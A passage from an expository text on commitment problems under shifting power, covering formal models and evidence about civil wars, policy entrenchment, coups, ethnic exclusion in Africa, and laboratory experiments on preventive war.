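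The same figures help explain why the war continues after the government recovers. Rebels who stop fighting return to a peace in which a strong government gives them nothing. In the example, that peace is worth about 2.5 to them, while continuing to fight is worth 4.73. With an 80 percent chance of stalemate each year, the war lasts five years on average.

If the government were weak one year in four, the two claims would add up to 9.62, less than 10, so a deal would be possible. The rebels gain from being dangerous often, as the poor did in nineteenth-century Germany, because the government then has to keep making concessions.

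Fearon built the model to explain why some civil wars last longer than others. Those that begin with a coup or a revolution tend to be short. Wars tend to be long when they set an ethnic minority on the periphery against state-backed settlers from the dominant group, or when rebels live on opium, diamonds or coca. Smuggling fits the model because it gives rebels an income while they fight. If it raises their wartime income in the example from 0.2 to 0.3, fighting becomes worth 5.16 to them, and the government has to offer them more. Settler wars fit because the government's lasting interest in the land gives it more reason to break a deal later.

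States that make peace with each other keep their armies, but rebels who make peace with their government usually have to disband theirs. *Civil War Termination* (2013) gives this as a reason why rebels often have to fight for all or nothing. A disbanded rebel army is hard to reassemble if the government breaks the agreement.

*Persistence of civil wars* offers another explanation for long wars, which is that civilian governments fear their own generals and therefore keep their armies too small to defeat the rebels. This explanation and Fearon's could both be true, and because both account for long wars, a war's length can't show which one applies.

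### Parties that make their laws hard to repeal

The same commitment problem can arise without fighting. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, which Powell sets out in detail, party A governs in any given year with probability γ and party B with probability 1 − γ. A party receives a payoff of 1 in a year when only its own policy is in force, β when both parties' policies are, and 0 when only its rival's is. The party in office can repeal the other's policy or leave it alone.

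If each always repeals the other's policy, A receives γ a year on average and B receives 1 − γ. If neither does, each receives about β. Both therefore prefer mutual tolerance when

β > max(γ, 1 − γ)

and patient parties can sustain it by threatening to go back to repealing everything. With β = 0.7, tolerance suits both as long as each governs between 30 and 70 percent of the time.

If A governs only 20 percent of the time, B can average 0.8 by repealing A's policy whenever it takes office, which is better than the 0.7 it would get from tolerance. A can threaten to repeal B's policy in return, but it is in office too rarely to deter B.

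A's one other option is to use its first term to make its policy hard to change. It might hand the policy to an agency whose procedures courts can review. This makes the policy clumsier and, in the example, a quarter less valuable to A, but B can no longer repeal it. A then averages 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.57 a year, compared with 0.2 if B can repeal the policy, and B averages 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both would have done better under tolerance, which is worth 0.7 to each. B would gladly promise tolerance to stop A from locking in its policy, but if A trusted the promise, B would repeal the policy and get 0.8.

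A's brief term in office is a temporary opportunity, as a recession is for the rich and a weak government is for rebels. A uses it to entrench a policy that works worse than it should for as long as it lasts. This is the most ordinary form of entrenchment, since A breaks no law.

In de Figueiredo's model, a party that expects to spend most of its time in opposition has a strong reason to lock in its policies while it holds power. Parties of roughly equal strength have less need to, because they can punish each other. Earlier writers had instead expected parties to lock in policies most when elections were hard to predict.

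De Figueiredo tested this prediction on American states, first with the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items in a spending bill. Politically weak fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely to propose it than those who could expect to keep control of the legislature. He and Richard Vanden Bergh also found support for the prediction in a study of administrative procedure acts, which set rules that agencies must follow. Powell regards this work as the strongest direct evidence for the general mechanism. It comes from stable legislatures, where losing power means a few years in opposition, so it is better evidence for the claim that weak parties entrench their policies than for any claim about coups.

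A government that dislikes its opponents' programs may also borrow more than it should, to make those programs harder to fund once the opponents take office. Powell takes this example from economic work on public debt. He also cites rulers who pass up investments that would make the country richer because the same investments would make it easier for the opposition to remove these rulers from power.

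### Rulers who gamble to keep office

In Powell's model of domestic politics, a ruling faction that may lose power chooses between accepting a settlement in a dispute with a foreign state and going to war. Whichever faction rules afterwards must give the other at least a share λ of the country's resources, enough to dissuade it from a coup or civil war, and λ is at most one half. The ruling faction keeps office with probability r if it settles, and with probability r′ if it fights and the country wins. The country wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the resources in dispute. If the country loses, both factions get nothing.

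No settlement can satisfy both the ruling faction and the foreign state when

p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ) > d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ]

The left side is what the faction gains from a better chance of keeping office, where r′ − r is the improvement in that chance and 1 − 2λ is the gap between a ruler's share and a loser's. The right side is the war's damage multiplied by the faction's expected peacetime share. If war does not improve the faction's chance of keeping office, the left side is zero or less and the faction settles.

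Suppose p = 0.7, d = 0.2, r = 0.3 and r′ = 0.9. The foreign state will concede up to 0.76 of the prize to avoid a war, while the war itself would leave the country with 0.56 on average. Whether the ruling faction accepts depends on what losers receive:

| | Losers get a tenth (λ = 0.1) | Losers get two fifths (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better chance of keeping office | 0.269 | 0.067 |
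| Loss from the war's damage | 0.068 | 0.092 |
| Ruling faction's payoff from the best settlement | 0.258 | 0.350 |
| Ruling faction's payoff from war | 0.459 | 0.325 |
| Result | War | Settlement |

The odds of victory, the damage and the chance of losing office are the same in both columns, so the results differ only because of the losers' share. The result switches at about λ = 0.37. A faction that will still have a decent share out of office has little reason to risk damaging the country to stay in power.

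When losers get only a tenth, the war raises the ruling faction's payoff by 0.20 and lowers the opposition's by 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.10. The opposition would be willing to give up enough to prevent the war, but once in office it would have no reason to do so. Powell notes that there would be no war in this example if each state acted as a single unit. He presents the model as a sketch and doesn't test it on historical cases.

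To turn the gamble into a grab for power at home, several parts of the model have to change. There is no longer a foreign state to make an offer, so the alternative to acting is the whole undamaged prize, divided by whoever ends up in office. The number p becomes the chance that the grab succeeds and r′ the chance of staying in power after it does. Failure also has to mean something different. A lost war ruins both factions in Powell's model, whereas a failed grab leaves the other faction in control. If the plotters then get nothing, the ruling faction acts when

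p(1 − d)[r′(1 − λ) + (1 − r′)λ] > r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ

With the same numbers, the faction attempts a power grab if λ is below about 0.24. At λ = 0.1, the grab is worth 0.459 to the faction and staying within the rules is worth 0.34. At λ = 0.4, the grab is worth 0.325 and staying within the rules is worth 0.46, so the faction accepts the risk of losing office.

If plotters who fail still receive the losers' share of what is left, the dividing line rises to about 0.34. A generous share for those who lose office lawfully makes a power grab less attractive, but giving failed plotters the same share makes a power grab safer to try.

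The lesson is also difficult to apply within a country because a grab for power may weaken the losing faction's ability to rebel. In Powell's model, λ is what the losing faction must receive to keep it from rebelling, so its own strength guarantees λ. If the ruling faction succeeds in disarming its rivals or dismissing their officers, λ falls. The ruling faction therefore gains more from the grab than the formula allows, and its rivals have more reason to stop it. Rulers have often removed rivals from government for this reason.

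### Cost, reversibility and legality

The actions in these models range from a clause in a statute to a war. They differ in how much they waste, in how easily the other side can undo them, and in whether they break the law:

| Early action | What it wastes | Can the other side undo it? | Is it legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a policy hard to repeal | Some of the policy's value, for as long as it lasts | With difficulty | Usually |
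| Running up public debt | Money for later programs | Not without default | Usually |
| Coup | Part of a year's income, or more if the damage lasts | In a later crisis | No |
| Rebellion | Part of each year's income until the war ends | Not after a secession | No |
| Foreign war to keep office | Part of the prize, with a risk of losing everything | No | Often, under the country's own law |
| Power grab by those in office | Part of the country's resources | Only by removing them | No, unless they change the rules first |

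Factions act more often when they risk or sacrifice less by doing so, because a smaller shift in power is then enough to make acting worthwhile. Entrenchment involves less risk and sacrifice than a coup, so it should be far more common and occur when much less is at stake. This may be one reason de Figueiredo could find it in ordinary state politics.

Preventive action is worth less to a faction if it can be reversed. If B could repeal A's policy by a simple vote even after A had locked it in, A would have given something up for no benefit. In the recession example, the coup was worth only about 21.5 to the rich because they expected to give the vote back in the next crisis. If they could have ended democracy for good, the coup would have been worth up to 72 to them, and they would have staged it in a normal year as well. A faction that fears a permanent loss will therefore look for an action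 its rivals can't reverse, even if that action destroys more.

The actions open to a faction depend largely on whether it is in office. A governing faction can often protect itself lawfully by writing procedures, filling posts or borrowing, while a faction outside government has mostly illegal options. The same fear of losing power may therefore lead to a new statute or a conspiracy, and observers who count only coups and revolts will miss much of its effect.

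Officeholders who lawfully entrench themselves can also provoke illegal early action by their rivals. A rule that protects those in office raises what they can secure next year, which shifts power against their rivals. Rivals who see the rule coming and can still stop it have the same reason to act early as the landowners who expected land reform.

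## The coup–civil war trap

The reasoning that leads landowners to back a coup before a land reform can also lead a ruler to purge his own government. Powerful rivals are well placed to overthrow him if he keeps them in office, but they may go home and start a rebellion if he removes them. The political scientist Philip Roessler calls this choice the coup–civil war trap. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asked why so many rulers in sub-Saharan Africa shut whole ethnic groups out of government when doing so could start a civil war. He traced the exclusion to a commitment problem among people who jointly control the state's armed forces, and later developed the argument in a book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (Roessler 2016).

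### How allies come to purge one another

Suppose two officers from different ethnic groups overthrow a president together. One becomes head of state and the other takes command of the army. Each puts people he trusts, mostly from his own group, into the barracks, the police and the presidential guard. Both gain from governing together because each has support in a part of the country that the other can't easily reach.

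The head of state could promise never to dismiss the army commander, and the commander could promise never to seize the presidency. Nobody can enforce either promise, because only the soldiers the two men command are strong enough to do so. Each therefore keeps his own men in place as insurance. But the men who protect each leader could also remove the other, through a coup or a purge. The political scientist Cullen Hendrix, in a short note on the book, describes how such precautions threaten the other members of the coalition and give them a reason to strike first.

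A small advantage from moving first can be enough to set off a coup or a purge, even if neither man wants sole power. A coup or purge can be over in hours and may do hardly any damage in itself. If it destroys a twentieth of the prize, Powell's condition for a first strike holds once moving first raises a side's chance of winning by about 0.03.

The head of state often moves first, because he can lawfully dismiss, transfer or arrest people. But his partners can see a purge coming. In Uganda, as Jack Paine recounts in *The Dictator’s Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), the northern prime minister, Milton Obote, purged southern officers and ministers in 1966. By 1971 Obote's own Langi group and the allied Acholi made up roughly three quarters of the army, and its commander, Idi Amin, belonged to neither. Amin overthrew Obote that year, claiming that Obote had met secretly with senior officers and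 decided to use the Langi and Acholi troops to disarm everyone else. Amin had a strong motive to invent the meeting, but the plan he described was close to what Obote had already done to the southerners. Amin then massacred Langi and Acholi soldiers and filled the army with men from his own Kakua group, Nubians and Sudanese rebels. He faced at least seven coup attempts and several ethnic rebellions before Tanzania drove him out.

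A ruler who fears a plot rarely knows who belongs to it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Risking War*, Roessler studied what African rulers did after failed coups and similar crises. They wanted to remove disloyal people and reward loyal ones but could not reliably tell them apart, so they often relied on ethnicity. Purging people by ethnicity also removes some who had no part in any plot, and it gives the rest of their group reason to expect worse.

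### Why a ruler accepts the risk of rebellion

Successful coups are the most common way for authoritarian governments to fall, accounting for 35 percent of collapses since 1945, according to figures that Paine cites. Plotters inside the government can prepare in secret and take power within hours. Rebels have to raise and arm men, hold some territory and cross the country, while the ruler still has the treasury, most of the army and the chance to call in foreign help.

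Suppose a ruler's allies have a 10 percent chance of overthrowing him each year, and a purge would cut the chance of a successful coup to 4 percent. The purge also creates a 10 percent chance each year that the excluded group rebels, and one in five rebellions overthrows him. His yearly chance of losing office falls from 10 to 6 percent, but the country now has about a 65 percent chance of a civil war within ten years. The purge would raise his risk of losing office only if more than three in five rebellions succeeded.

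The ruler can make this trade partly because villagers and soldiers in the rebel region suffer most of the harm from the war, whereas a coup would mostly harm him. Fearon deliberately set wars of this kind aside. In Roessler's argument, the commitment problem explains why the allies cannot trust each other, and the difference in who suffers helps explain why the ruler prefers the more destructive outcome.

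In a state with few officials outside the capital, a ruler governs distant regions through people who have followers there. Bleck (2020), reviewing Roessler's book, points out that excluding a group creates resentment and also deprives the government of these brokers, so it knows less about what is happening in the region and has less influence over it.

Darfur, in western Sudan, is Roessler's main example. General Omar al-Bashir took power in 1989 together with an Islamist movement whose leading figure was Hassan al-Turabi. When a rebellion began in Darfur in the early 1990s, the government defeated it with the help of Islamists from the Fur and Zaghawa, two of the region's non-Arab peoples. Bashir and Turabi later came to fear each other, and their struggle ended with Turabi in opposition and the movement split along regional lines. According to *Very Best Friends* (2018), a blog review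 of the book, the government no longer had its Fur and Zaghawa allies when rebellion broke out again in 2003, and it relied mostly on Arab militias and used indiscriminate violence.

Sometimes the rebels win. In Chad, Hissène Habré took power with Zaghawa allies who included Idriss Déby. By the late 1980s Habré and these allies feared each other. After a failed coup in 1989, Déby fled to Sudan, organized a rebellion there and overthrew Habré.

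### What the African data show

For the 2011 article, Roessler combined the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which records the ethnic groups that had a place in the central government each year, with his own data on the ethnicity of people who conspired in coups and rebellions. The book's analysis covers 35 African countries from 1946 to 2005.

He found that excluding a group from government made it more likely to rebel but less likely to attempt a coup. Paine recalculated from the book's data and found that included groups were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

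He also found that rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than other groups in the government. This result is the most specific to his theory, because a ruler who only favored his own people would have less reason to single out those allies. A fearful ruler should worry about them most, since they have the contacts, weapons and experience to take power again.

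In the first three years after being purged from government, co-conspirators and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. Rebellion is rare in any one year, so even this higher risk can leave most purged groups at peace. For example, if the risk were a quarter of one percent a year while a group shared power, it would be 4 percent a year after the purge, and about 88 percent of purged groups would still be at peace three years later.

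The purge can't account for the whole difference either, because rulers choose whom to purge and may pick allies who are already preparing to fight. Some of those groups would have rebelled or staged a coup anyway. The data on conspirators have a weakness too, since governments sometimes invent plots or blame the wrong people, and researchers can't always correct the record decades later. Roessler's dissertation offers some support from a different comparison, in which the risk of civil war rose significantly in the five years after a regime crisis. But a crisis might also weaken a government and so make rebellion more likely without any purge.

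### Congo from 1996 to 1998

The war that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 1998 was between men who had won the previous war together. In 1996 Rwanda, Uganda and several other African governments joined to overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled the country, then called Zaire, for three decades. They worked through a Congolese rebel alliance nominally led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila, while a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, ran the military campaign. Their forces marched more than 1,500 kilometers to the capital, Kinshasa, in seven months. In May 1997 Kabila became president and Kabarebe, still a Rwandan citizen, became chief of staff of the new Congolese army.

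Kabila held the presidency and had a network of supporters from his home region of Katanga, but his army's top officer, Kabarebe, answered to another government. Kabarebe had a battalion of elite Rwandan troops in Kinshasa and the support of Congolese Tutsi. *How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa's Deadliest War* (2017), an extract from a book by Roessler and Harry Verhoeven, follows the breakdown almost day by day. Kabila and Kabarebe quarreled over how to rebuild the army and how to stop insurgents from crossing the border into Rwanda. Searches for weapons became common even at meetings of the Council of Ministers.

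In mid-July 1998 Kabila dismissed Kabarebe as chief of staff. He then flew to Cuba, and while he was away a rumor spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane on its return. Kabila cut the visit short. On July 27 Kabarebe drove to the presidential palace with heavily armed guards and asked to see Kabila, hoping to deny the rumor. Near midnight, state television announced that Rwandan troops had 48 hours to leave.

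Only a few advisers knew of the decision beforehand. African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics* describes it as a hasty move meant to catch the Rwandans off guard. Kabarebe flew out the next day. On August 2 the army's best brigade, which was loyal to him, rebelled in the east. He led an assault by air on Kitona, near the Atlantic coast, which gave his troops a route to Kinshasa. Kabila fled to Katanga and kept the presidency only because Angola and Zimbabwe sent aircraft and troops. The war soon split the country nearly in half and caused between 3.5 and 6 million deaths, many from disease and hunger.

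This sequence matches the theory closely. Two armed networks shared a state, neither could rely on the other's promises, and the president acted while he still could. Nobody has shown that Kabarebe planned to kill Kabila, but the theory requires only that each man thought the other might act against him.

Rwanda also had grounds for fear. The conflict research organization Crisis Group reported that Kabila had been in contact with armed groups in the east before the rebellion began. It thought he had probably also met former soldiers of the Rwandan army that the current government had defeated in 1994. Crisis Group took this to mean that Kabila had seen a threat coming and was trying to adjust the military balance. Rwanda would have seen the same contacts as preparation for an attack.

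In *When Comrades Go to War*, a summary of their research, Verhoeven and Roessler blame the war between the former allies on a lack of institutions. The allies had put fighting before building any organization that could settle disputes or divide the spoils of victory, and they were at war with each other within fifteen months of winning. Chemouni (2018), reviewing the book that came out of this research, finds the argument compelling but notes that it leaves room for other causes, including access to minerals, grievances and competition between states. He thinks Rwanda's worries about its security were probably the immediate cause of the earlier war against Mobutu.

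Congo is also an unusual case for a theory about rivals inside a country, because Rwanda still had an army across the border after Kabila sent its troops away. The rebellion therefore began within six days and nearly took the capital, so expelling the troops gave Kabila much less protection than most rulers could expect from a purge. Roessler selected Congo because his statistical analysis marked it as a "typical case" of former allies falling out. The interviews he and Verhoeven conducted on all sides are good evidence of how such a breakdown happens, but they provide little evidence of how often allies fall out, because the case was chosen for its fit.

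### Why many rulers share power anyway

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, traced the ethnicity of about 4,000 cabinet ministers in fifteen African countries from independence to 2004, and identified it for more than 90 percent of them. For each additional ten percentage points of a group's population share, its share of cabinet posts was on average about 7.7 points higher. Perfectly proportional sharing would give ten points, and a cabinet chosen without regard to group size would give zero. If leaders always gained by purging rival groups, each government would instead consist of a single ethnic group.

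The ruler's own group held a share of posts about 11 percentage points larger than its share of the population. In a typical cabinet of 25, that means the leadership itself and fewer than two extra ministers. The pattern held for the most powerful posts, such as defense and finance. Large groups received somewhat less than a proportional share.

Francois and his colleagues explain this with a model in which a ruler has to prevent both revolutions and coups. Excluded groups revolt if they are numerous enough, and a revolution permanently destroys part of the value of holding office. The alternative is to wait until the ruler dies or leaves for some other reason and hope to do better under the next one. The largest share of the population that the ruler can safely leave out is

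δε(1 − r) / [r(1 − δ)]

where ε is the yearly chance that he leaves for such reasons, r is the fraction of the value of office that survives a revolution, and δ is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's. With δ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.9, he can exclude 21 percent of the population. If a revolution would destroy a fifth of the value instead of a tenth, he can exclude 47.5 percent, because the excluded have more to lose by fighting. If he is half as likely to leave office on his own, the 21 percent falls to about 11, because waiting is less attractive.

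A ruler must separately reward ministers to prevent a coup. A minister stays loyal only if his posts are worth at least his chance of succeeding in a coup multiplied by what he would have as ruler. If a coup has one chance in four of succeeding, his posts must be worth at least a quarter of what he would have as ruler. Ministers from large groups need less each, since as rulers they would have to share the spoils with more of their own people. A ruler who wants to prevent coups while giving away as little as possible therefore includes the largest groups and leaves out the smallest.

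These findings conflict with Roessler's less than they seem to. A ruler can give a rival group the ministry of agriculture but keep its officers out of the presidential guard, and a count of ministers wouldn't show the exclusion. The sample also omits several countries with long ethnic civil wars, including Sudan, Chad, Angola and Burundi. By Roessler's count, the fifteen countries in the sample had only five rebellions from 1960 to 2004. Francois and colleagues take this as support for a model in which rulers prevent revolutions, but it also means that their evidence comes mostly from places where the trap rarely led to civil war.

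Roessler came to think that the distribution of strength between groups explains why some rulers share power. In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, Roessler and Ohls argue that power sharing can last without outside enforcement only when both the ruler's group and its rival could plausibly retake the capital after losing their place in government. They judge this mostly by a group's size and how close it lives to the capital. Excluding a strong rival is too dangerous, so the ruler reluctantly shares power despite the higher risk of a coup. The strength of the ruler's own group then discourages the rival from using its government positions to seize full control, because the ousted group could fight its way back.

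In Powell's model of rulers who gamble to keep office, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the share that losers can expect. Here each group's ability to retake the capital secures that share for it. This does not prevent coups. Benin and Ghana, two of Roessler's examples, are small countries whose regional groups could all threaten the capital. Both had a series of coups after independence, though neither permanently excluded a major group.

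Paine objects that a faction strong enough to win a rebellion is usually strong enough to carry out a coup. A ruler who faces a stronger rival therefore has more to fear both from excluding it and from including it. In his model, the ruler and one other faction divide the state's revenue, which is worth 1. A faction inside the government receives a fixed share, and the ruler can add to it later. An excluded faction receives only what the ruler offers. The ruler decides whether to include the faction before he knows how much he will be able to offer, and the faction fights if the offer is too small.

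Suppose the fixed share is 0.3, any fight destroys a fifth of the revenue, and the most the ruler can offer later is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 0.7. The three factions below differ only in how well they could fight:

| | Weak faction | Strong faction | Strong faction with deep roots in the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rebellion would succeed | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a coup would succeed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
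| Risk of a rebellion if the ruler excludes it | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk of a coup attempt if he includes it | 14% | 43% | 66% |
| Ruler's payoff from excluding it | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ruler's payoff from including it | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Ruler's choice | Exclude | Include | Exclude |

The middle column is the situation that Roessler and Ohls describe. In the last column the faction is just as dangerous outside the government, but the ruler excludes it anyway, despite an 80 percent risk of rebellion. The ruler switches to exclusion when a coup's chance of success reaches about 0.78. Paine cites Angola after independence, where the ruler faced a high risk of rebellion but the risk of a coup was too high to share power. Conversely, a new government can have to include even a small faction, because a minority that the colonial army had favored might respond to a purge with a coup.

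Other enemies can also change the ruler's choice. Suppose a revolutionary movement would take over with probability 0.5 if the ruler and the strong faction in the middle column are divided, and 0.2 if they govern together. If the faction would lose everything under the revolutionaries, a coup becomes less attractive to it. It accepts a total share of 0.375 instead of 0.6, and the risk of a coup attempt falls from 43 to 11 percent. The ruler's overall chance of being overthrown falls from 32 to 27 percent, even though he now faces a second enemy. Paine uses this result to explain the long survival of governments in Malaysia, where business elites feared the communists, and in white-ruled South Africa.

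If a faction could keep nine tenths of what a successful coup would bring even under the revolutionaries, it asks for 0.71 and the risk of a coup attempt rises to 59 percent. Paine cites Egypt's army in 2011 as a partner that would lose little by siding with the protesters. When a faction and an outside movement are even closer, he finds that a stronger movement leads the ruler to exclude the faction.

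### Nationalism and grievance

Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, who created the Ethnic Power Relations data, explain ethnic civil wars differently. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010) treats these wars as contests between groups that each claim a right to rule in the name of their people. Using global data from 1946 to 2005, the three found that groups were more likely to fight the government if it excluded them, especially if they had recently lost power. Groups that could mobilize many people or had fought before were also more likely to fight. *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013), by Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug, puts more weight on grievances over political and economic inequality between groups.

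Both explanations predict that excluded groups rebel more often, so that finding doesn't favor either one. But Roessler also found that rulers were quicker to remove the allies who had just helped them win than to remove strangers, which is the opposite of what nationalism or favoritism would predict. Fear also more easily explains why excluding a group lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of rebellion, because grievance gives groups that already share power no particular reason to attempt more coups.

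It is harder to tell why excluded groups rebel. Cederman, Wimmer and Min found that a recent loss of power made rebellion more likely, which could be due to anger at the loss. Roessler's sixteenfold increase could be due to the same anger, or to the soldiers and contacts that purged allies take with them. He does not deny that grievance matters. Darfur gives some reason to think that networks matter too, because the government contained the earlier rebellion while it still had allies there and failed to contain the later one after purging them. But the purge could also have deepened the grievance.

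Simple comparisons of included and excluded groups can also mislead because rulers choose whom to exclude. Exclusion looks safer than it is if rulers include the groups they fear most, and more dangerous than it is if they exclude those groups. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models this choice as a response to the threat that a challenger poses. In *Who Inherits the State?* (2016), Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman instead used differences between British and French colonial rule, which influenced who held power at independence before any new ruler could choose. They still found that exclusion made conflict more likely. This supports the claim, shared by both explanations, that exclusion leads to rebellion, but leaves open why rulers exclude groups.

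### Where the trap applies

The trap arises only in states where nothing but force protects a partner's position. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler genuinely shares power only when he gives up enough of it that breaking his word would hurt him, for example by letting an independent body enforce the deal. They describe weak institutions as a "Catch-22", because a ruler who could ignore such a body cannot use it to make his promise believable. He can then only let the partner keep armed men, which, as Paine points out in another paper, also makes it easier for the partner to overthrow him. Where a ruling party reliably hands out rewards and has its own people throughout the army, rulers face less risk of a coup and can include rivals more safely.

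The trap also requires rivals with forces of their own inside the state. A finance minister with no support in the army can't stage a coup. And the ruler must need his rivals, usually to control regions that his own officials cannot reach. A ruler whose police and tax collectors reach every district loses much less when he purges a rival, and automated forces might reduce his need for rivals further.

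Roessler tested the theory only in sub-Saharan Africa, where these conditions were common in the decades after independence. Paine's figures for authoritarian governments around the world from 1945 to 2010 suggest that part of the pattern is more general. In about a third of the years he counted, the government excluded ethnic groups that made up at least a quarter of the population. Armed conflict occurred in 30 percent of those years and 15 percent of the others. These are raw comparisons, and poor countries may have both more exclusion and more war. The figures also don't show whether fear of a coup was the motive. Individual cases fit the theory better. In Cuba, Fulgencio Batista relied on a small circle of officers and shut out landowners and businesspeople before the revolution that overthrew him. The reviewer in *Very Best Friends* suggests Syria as another example, where a small group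 of Alawites around Hafez al-Assad came to dominate the regime.

Ethnic groups have a home base that many other factions lack. A purged general from a distant province can go home to people who will hide him and fight for him, while the dismissed leaders of a party or a company usually have no such territory. When a faction cannot credibly threaten rebellion, the ruler no longer has to choose between the danger of a coup and that of a civil war, and he can exclude the faction at little risk. Its members therefore have more reason to act before he removes them, since they will have little chance afterwards.

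## What experiments and historical cases show

Rulers who purge their allies rarely leave a reliable record of why they did it. In Roessler's African data, excluded groups rebel more often, but researchers have to infer the fear that is supposed to drive the exclusion. Experimenters, by contrast, can remove the commitment problem and keep everything else the same, including the shift in power.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

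In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek had participants bargain knowing that power would shift from one side to the other. In some games nothing held the rising side to its promises about how to divide the stakes later. In others power still shifted, but there was no commitment problem. Conflict was much more frequent when the rising side could not commit. This supports Fearon's claim that the danger comes from the unenforceable promise, not from the shift in power itself.

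Quek also tested private information, Fearon's other explanation for war. When power was shifting, he found no significant difference in conflict between players with private information and players without it. The result doesn't rule out private information as a cause of war in general. A declining side that already has reason to fight may do so whatever it knows about its opponent, in which case secrecy would add little to the risk of conflict.

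*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022; CeDEx, University of Nottingham) measures the effect in a larger experiment with students in Nanjing, China. Each pair of students had two pies of ten tokens to divide, one after the other. At each stage the rising player proposed a division, and the declining player accepted it or fought for all 20 tokens. A fight cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning at the first stage and 30 percent at the second.

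The declining player could expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting at once. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to give anything in the second, so theory predicts a fight every time. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of being attacked could not have been a motive.

Two variations remove the reason to fight. In one, the declining player's first-stage chance is 70 percent, so fighting is worth 9 tokens and an offer of 10 beats it. In the other, the odds stay at 80 percent but the rising player's offer for the second stage is binding. Four more versions keep the original odds and change something else:

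| Version of the game | Predicted early fights | Observed early fights | Observed when the first offer was all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | Always | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift in power | Never | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding second offer | Never | 44.3% | 31.8% when both offers totaled at least 11 |
| Free chat before each round | Always | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner for 20 rounds | Always | 37.4% | 32.5% |
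| Fighting costs 1 token | Always | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Never | 26.8% | 7.8% |

The first three rows differ in the direction the theory predicts, but the gaps are modest. Students fought in 41 percent of games where a peaceful deal was available. Some of these fights were sensible because the rising player had offered too little, but a quarter of the players offered all 10 tokens turned them down for a fight worth 9 on average. People evidently fight for other reasons too, such as resentment at unequal terms, and a historian who found a declining faction attacking could not tell these fights from preventive ones. The last column gives a fairer comparison because it covers only players who received the best possible first offer. Among them, the larger shift nearly doubled the rate of fighting.

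The declining players were right to be suspicious. When the original game reached its second stage, rising players gave up an average of only 0.47 of the 10 tokens. They could announce their planned offers in advance, but the announcements did not affect whether declining players fought.

Non-binding chat made a difference. Many pairs who could chat settled on an equal split, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second or 5 tokens in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens about 66 percent of the time without chat and 31 percent of the time with it. Splitting equally over two stages works only if the rising player keeps his word in the second, which the theory predicts he won't.

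Being able to make a binding offer did not increase the rising player's average earnings, which were 3.6 tokens, against 3.7 in the original game. He still offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 percent of games, and at other times he offered more than he had to. The declining player's average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens. A rising faction that expected the same result would have little incentive to bind itself, even though in theory it should gain the whole surplus by doing so.

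The cost of fighting had a larger effect than anything else Abbink and colleagues varied, which agrees with Powell's formula. In an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), early fighting was more common when the future counted for more, as the formula also predicts.

The subjects were students who played for about ten dollars and knew the exact odds at each stage from the instructions. Factions that risk prison or death may be more cautious, and they have to guess the odds.

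### Wars between states

The political scientist Graham Allison studied 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and counted war in 12 of them. His count doesn't show that the declining side started the war, or that it did so because of the decline. It can also be unclear whether a country counts as rising or declining. Abbink and colleagues point out that Germany before 1914 was rising relative to Britain, yet some of its strategists wanted an early war with Russia because Russia was rising faster.

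The theory concerns shifts in power that have not happened yet, so a statistical test needs a measure of what leaders expected. Many studies use shifts that have already taken place. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) instead estimates the shifts that states could have anticipated, and finds that war is more likely when the expected shift is large. The estimate is the weak point, because a forecast built from data on armies and industry may differ from what leaders expected. Leaders also seldom write down that they attacked to avoid having to accept worse peace terms later. They have reason to claim self-defense and, after a defeat, to say that they had no choice.

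The power shifts in the data are also a selected group. A state that expects to be attacked if it arms openly may not arm, or may offer its rival concessions. The shifts most likely to cause war then never happen, and those that do happen are disproportionately ones that rivals could tolerate. The correlation between power shifts and war could therefore be weak even if states strongly fear attack.

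*Known Unknowns*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), builds this point into a model in which states choose whether to arm. If everyone can see an arms program, the threat of a preventive strike deters states from starting one, and peace holds. War becomes possible when a state might finish a program before its rival detects it. Suppose a state would lose 0.5 if its rival completed a program and 0.2 if it launched a strike that reliably destroyed the program. The state strikes if it thinks the chance that a program exists is above 40 percent, so it may be wrong up to three times in five. If it would lose only 0.1 by striking, a suspicion above 20 percent would be enough. A state that loses less by striking is thus more likely to attack a rival that was not arming.

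Debs and Monteiro illustrate their model with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States went to war partly over weapons programs that inspectors later found Iraq was no longer running. The case fits the model, but the Bush administration had several motives and greatly underestimated the cost of the war, so we can't tell from it how much the fear of a future shift in power contributed.

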